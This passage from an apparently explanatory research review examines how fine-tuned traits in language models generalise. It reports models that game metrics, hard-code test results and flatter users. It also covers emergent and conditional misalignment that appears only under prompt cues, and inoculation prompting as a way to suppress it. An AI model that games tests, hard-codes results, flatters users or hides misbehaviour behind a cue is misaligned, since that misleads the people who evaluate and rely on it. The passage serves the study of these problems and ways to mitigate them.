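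The choice of test matters at least as much as the template. On AdvBench, an older set of 520 harmful requests, the model trained and tested with plain chat gave harmful answers to 0.26%, compared with 0.19% before training. A study that used AdvBench alone would have reported almost no harm. DirectHarm4 is biased the other way, because the team chose categories of request that had often drawn harmful answers after fine-tuning. The training data also mattered. Harmful answers under plain chat rose from 2.8% to 36.3% after a single run on OpenOrca, a general instruction dataset, but didn't rise at all on DirectHarm4 after training on medical conversations.

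Developers can also add harmful requests with safe replies to the training data. When Lyu and colleagues added 2,483 of these, harmful answers on DirectHarm4 fell to between 0.3% and 2.5% with the chat templates used for training. But most of the added requests were short and direct, like those in the test, so the team also wrote 100 requests that began like a word problem and ended with a harmful demand. Refusals carried over only partly to this new form. The model trained and tested with the plain chat template gave harmful answers to 22 of the 100 without the safety examples and 14 with them, compared with 4 before any fine-tuning.

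### Misbehaviour behind a cue

Llama's loss of refusals was an unintended effect of harmless training. In other experiments, researchers deliberately train a model on bad examples to see how far the bad behaviour spreads. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code, for example, may also praise dictators or give dangerous medical advice. This spread from narrow bad examples to broad harmful behaviour is called emergent misalignment.

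Developers can reduce this misalignment by mixing good examples in with the bad ones or by training on good examples afterwards. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that after either remedy, the behaviour can still appear when the prompt contains a cue. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation, then asked the models eight open questions unrelated to programming. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time. When a system prompt asked for answers as Python strings, the rate was 25.0%. For GPT-4.1, the rates were at most 2.1% without this prompt and 43.3% with it.

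The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous recipes for fish dishes and the rest were normal recipes without fish. GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but up to 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the questions mentioned fishing or the sea. These answers showed harmful behaviour that had never appeared in the recipes, so the model had learned more than how to write poisonous fish recipes.

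Training on good examples afterwards worked better. After 10,000 of them, GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers was close to zero on the ordinary questions and 0.41%, or about one in 250, with the coding prompt. Dubiński and colleagues stress that the second rate is about ten times the first, but the training still removed most of the misalignment seen with the coding prompt.

As with Lin and colleagues' Sokoban models, the trained behaviour appeared when the test resembled the training. The practical risk is different, because testing a skill in the training format shows the model's best performance, while a developer who tests for misalignment with ordinary questions may miss it completely.

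Averaged over the eight questions, GPT-4o's misalignment under the coding prompt rose steadily with the share of insecure code in its training data, but on one question, about what the model would wish for, it rose and then fell. The team repeated the training six times at three of the mixtures, and the confidence intervals for the high and low points didn't overlap, so chance is an unlikely explanation. An average over so few questions can hide large changes on individual questions.

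### Inoculation prompting

Developers can deliberately create the kind of cue that hides bad behaviour by accident, then leave it out when people use the model. Inoculation prompting does this by asking for the unwanted trait during training. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) illustrated the method with GPT-4.1 and mathematics answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. Ordinary fine-tuning taught the model both traits. When every training example began with an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later replied to ordinary questions in English but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model learned to reply in Spanish but without the capitals.

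A simple calculation shows why this might work. Suppose $p$ is the probability that the model already gives to the next token of a training answer, and $z$ is the score, or logit, from which it calculates that probability. The training loss is $-\log p$, and its slope with respect to the score is

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p)}{\partial z} = p - 1$$

If the next token begins a Spanish word and the model predicts English, the token's probability $p$ might be 0.02. The slope of the loss with respect to the token's logit is then −0.98, so training pushes strongly towards Spanish. If the prompt includes an instruction to use Spanish, $p$ might be 0.9, and the slope is only −0.1. The model then has little left to learn about using Spanish, but if it still gives capitals a low probability, training pushes strongly towards capitals.

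Tan and colleagues' experiments fit this account. Prompts that didn't describe the unwanted trait failed to suppress emergent misalignment, even when they closely resembled one that worked. In another test, the researchers taught a small Qwen model that an assistant called Bob speaks Spanish. Telling the model that it was Bob then worked as an inoculation against Spanish. A similar link between the name Alice and capital letters had a weaker effect, so the method is not fully predictable even with harmless traits.

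The same approach works on values. Tan and colleagues trained models on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment, one of which contained only unusual tastes in art and music. A system prompt describing the model as malicious greatly reduced the later misalignment in all three cases, but the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data, such as writing insecure code. The prompt described malice in general, so it targeted the broad behaviour, and the difference may not mean that narrow behaviour carries over more reliably.

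Inoculated models often still show the trait when a prompt cues it, and it is hard to predict which prompts will do so. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against a dataset that makes a model adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler when the prompt asks for a certain answer format. They excluded one of ten runs because the inoculation had failed. In the other nine, the models almost never adopted the persona without a system prompt, compared with 31% of the time without inoculation. With the inoculation prompt, they adopted it almost every time. Some prompts that shared only a few words with the inoculation prompt, or asked for the opposite, also brought the persona back. A single prompt could have no effect on some of the trained models but bring out the persona 90% of the time in others. A different inoculation prompt worked in every run, and only prompts very close to it restored the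 persona.

The source of the training answers also mattered. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. The prompt later produced misaligned answers to other questions 21.6% of the time when another model had written the false answers, and 11.6% of the time when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. With DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning before each false answer reduced the rate from 6.3% to 3.1%, perhaps because the reasoning explained that the user wanted a wrong answer. Training on the model's own answers was also beneficial in Hou and colleagues' experiments, but there it helped a wanted ability spread further rather than limiting the spread of an unwanted trait.

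### Harmless and harmful traits under the same treatment

A method that suppresses an unwanted trait may also suppress a wanted one. Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, measured both kinds of trait in six experiments. Nearly every training answer showed a wanted trait and an unwanted one, such as historical background alongside dangerous advice on extreme sports. Only 5% of the answers had the wanted trait alone.

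Plain inoculation put the same prompt before every answer. The team's own version, stratified inoculation, repeated the clean answers until they made up a quarter of the training data and put various other prompts before them. This gave the model direct examples of how to behave when nobody asks for the unwanted trait. The table shows average scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, from later tests with a standard prompt that calls the model a helpful assistant.

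| Wanted / unwanted trait | Unwanted, untrained | Unwanted, ordinary fine-tuning | Unwanted, inoculated | Unwanted, stratified | Wanted, inoculated | Wanted, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French / capital letters | 4.9 | 83.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 52.9 | 71.2 |
| Stated confidence / poetic style | 7.1 | 67.4 | 16.4 | 11.4 | 67.9 | 81.0 |
| Self-introduction / flattery | 27.8 | 69.2 | 47.1 | 22.9 | 93.6 | 95.4 |
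| Historical background / dangerous sports advice | 16.1 | 81.8 | 58.3 | 22.5 | 76.7 | 83.0 |
| Technical terms / harmful financial advice | 8.0 | 89.9 | 76.7 | 17.4 | 87.9 | 80.1 |
| Conditional advice / dangerous medical advice | 22.9 | 94.7 | 73.3 | 22.9 | 82.9 | 90.2 |

With plain inoculation, the values carried over from the training prompt to the standard one much more than the two styles did. Inoculation left 8% of the increase in capital letters that ordinary fine-tuning had caused, 15% of the increase in poetic style, 47% of the increase in flattery, and 64% to 84% of the increase in the three kinds of harmful advice.

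Differences between models don't fully explain this, because the team used the same 7-billion-parameter Qwen model for capital letters and for sports advice. Differences in scoring might explain it, since a program counted the capitals while language models judged the other traits. Another possible explanation, based on the calculation above, is that a model with safety training resists giving reckless advice even when the prompt requests it, but readily writes in capitals when asked. The inoculation prompt would then leave much more of the harmful trait for fine-tuning to teach. Scoring the models under each inoculation prompt before fine-tuning would help to test this.

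The stratified version greatly reduced the difference between styles and values. It reduced the unwanted trait in all six experiments and raised the wanted one in five, though two of those five increases could be due to chance. The exception was technical vocabulary, which fell by 7.8 points. The results also depended on the test prompt, and a harmless style can also return unexpectedly. Across six kinds of prompt that didn't ask for the unwanted trait, the plainly inoculated model's average score for capitals was 31.1, compared with 11.5 under the standard prompt.

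### Instruction following and dangerous advice in one RL run

*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) also compares values and skills within the same training run, using reinforcement learning. The model was given questions that asked for advice and set precise formatting requirements for the answer, such as a title in a certain kind of bracket. Another language model scored how dangerous the advice was, and a program scored how well the answer met the requirements. Each score determined half of the reward.

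O'Brien and colleagues ran the study mainly to test a new way of inoculating. Before fine-tuning, they trained a 120-billion-parameter model on documents about AI systems that misbehave only in a special context, marked by a newly invented token. They then put the token in the prompt while rewarding the dangerous advice, and tested the model without the token.

Instruction following improved steadily in every run, and by nearly the same amount with and without the token. Misalignment was much less regular. It began to rise at very different times in different runs, so its final level depended partly on when the team stopped training. Without the token, the models were also more misaligned when the test question, like the training questions, made demands about the form of the answer. Ordinary inoculation prompting mostly avoided this problem.

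This is the best evidence here that a value can carry over more erratically than a skill, since both came from the same answers and the same reward. But the inoculation targeted only the dangerous advice, and the model probably started from very different points on the two tasks. Even an untrained model meets some demands about form, so RL has successes to reinforce from the beginning. A model that almost never gives dangerous advice must first produce some by chance, which can take longer in some runs than in others. This could make the timing irregular for any rare behaviour, harmful or not.

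In a simpler version that rewarded only dangerous advice, a model without inoculation gave misaligned answers almost every time, on both similar and very different questions. Some of the irregularity in misalignment may therefore come from the attempts to contain it.

In supervised fine-tuning experiments, the invented token reduced much of the harm from training while still allowing harmless styles to carry over. Models learned to give risky advice in German, Shakespearean English, verse or capitals. Misalignment on unrelated tests was 17% for the prepared model and 41% for a model that saw the same prompts without the preparatory documents. The styles still appeared without the token, though capitals and verse appeared less often than after ordinary inoculation prompting.

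The boundary was easy to cross by accident. None of the tests contained the token, but a related ordinary word in the prompt raised misalignment on unrelated questions from 17% to between 27% and 37%. The method also did not work consistently in a 30-billion-parameter model and gave mixed results in one with 550 billion. These failures make it hard to tell how much of the unevenness comes from values in general and how much from this method of restraining them.

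### Differences among value traits

Values can also differ greatly from each other. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, also used an invented token, but taught the model its meaning by training only the numbers that represent the token. They then fine-tuned the model with the token as the inoculation prompt, mixed in clean examples under other prompts, and removed the token before testing.

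The table shows how much of each unwanted trait appeared in two of the models when no prompt asked for it. Gaming a metric means getting a high score without doing the task as intended. Hard-coding means writing a program that returns the expected test results instead of solving the problem. Hard-coding and agreement with wrong answers are measured as percentages, and the other two traits are scored from 0 to 100.

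| Unwanted trait | Qwen, no inoculation | Qwen, invented token | OLMo, no inoculation | OLMo, invented token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaming a metric | 78.4 | 15.4 | 44.2 | 18.6 |
| Hard-coding test results | 96.3 | 4.4 | 87.1 | 5.6 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer | 29.8 | 27.4 | 14.9 | 18.1 |
| Harassment | 24.7 | 20.2 | 8.8 | 19.7 |

The method worked well against gaming and hard-coding but hardly affected agreement with wrong answers in Qwen. In OLMo, both agreement with wrong answers and harassment increased. All four behaviors concern what a model is willing to do, so a general statement about how values carry over would hide most of these differences. The invented token doesn't fully explain the successes, because stratified inoculation with an English prompt worked about as well against hard-coding. The English prompt also did better than the invented token against agreement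 with wrong answers in Qwen, at 17.7%.

Harmless traits were not always stable either. In the experiments on harmful advice and unusual tastes, Africa and Holmes wanted the models to keep adding historical background to their answers. With the trained token, Qwen and Gemma did so about as often as after stratified inoculation, or more often. OLMo did so in only 15% to 49% of its answers, compared with about half after stratified inoculation. Control models trained on the same examples without the token kept adding the background, so the drop came from the token, not the data.

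### Refusal and toxicity across languages

Values can carry over to a new language, even though it changes the context more than a new template does and the model may know it less well. In *Preference Tuning for Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained multilingual models on English examples to prefer harmless continuations of a text over toxic ones. The models then produced much less toxic text in many other languages too.

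Refusal looked less reliable across languages in tests from 2026. English-only refusal training fell short in other European languages, and the internal signal associated with refusal was weak in four African languages. These findings are consistent with the earlier one because avoiding toxic text and refusing a request are different tasks. A model can avoid toxic text by writing something bland, even if it understands little of the prompt, but it has to understand a request to refuse it correctly. A low refusal rate may therefore partly reflect poor language skills.

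Skills also carry over unevenly between languages. In Dobler and colleagues' tests, training on English puzzles helped less in Swahili than in French. To find out whether refusal carries over more unevenly than skills do, researchers would need to train one model on both a skill and refusals in English, then test both in the same other languages. Lyu and colleagues made a similar comparison across templates.

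### Are values more erratic than skills?

The experiments offer some support for the idea that values carry over more erratically than skills. Under a familiar template, the standard deviation between Lyu and colleagues' runs was 0.2 to 0.6 points for mathematics scores and 0.8 to 3.7 points for harmful answers. The persona experiments varied far more between runs. So did misalignment in O'Brien and colleagues' RL experiments, while instruction following improved smoothly.

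But skills look much less steady once the context changes. When Lyu and colleagues tested their models with unfamiliar templates, the standard deviation for mathematics reached 2.8 points, and some averages fell below the untrained score. The Sokoban models went from nearly perfect to zero when the moves had new names, and coding agents lost most of their ability in another harness. Training in think mode can also unintentionally affect no-think mode. Values can be stable. An agent trained to be cautious with permissions kept nearly all of that caution when its prompt was shortened, though that is a mild change.

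Skills and values also play different roles in most of these experiments. The researchers want to teach the skill, and they usually choose training settings that teach it well. Either the model loses the value by accident, as Llama lost refusal, or the researchers try to suppress it. Training that pushes a trait in two directions is more likely to produce irregular results. Tan and colleagues avoided this difference in roles in their experiment with Spanish and capitals by suppressing each trait in turn while keeping the other. Doing the same with a skill and a value would show whether the value is still less predictable when researchers want to keep it.

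Differences in scoring also affect the comparison. A mathematics test usually has hundreds of questions with fixed answers, while several misalignment results depend on eight open-ended questions graded by a language model. The rate of harmful behaviour also tends to start near zero, so a large change in a model's tendencies may not show up until some answers cross the judge's threshold. Lyu and colleagues, for instance, counted only answers rated 5 on a five-point harmfulness scale. If every answer became one point more harmful, the reported rate would rise only by the share that had previously scored 4.

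Leaving incoherent answers out of a misalignment rate can exaggerate a change in a model's values. In Dymkiewicz and colleagues' financial experiment, a model trained only on harmless financial advice had a misalignment rate of 17.4%, compared with 3.3% for the untrained model. These rates cover only answers that were coherent enough to judge, which were about 240 of the trained model's 1,200 and 1,159 of the untrained model's. As a share of all 1,200 answers, the coherent harmful ones made up about 3.5% for the trained model and 3.2% for the untrained one, so most of the apparent change in values came from a drop in the number of coherent answers.
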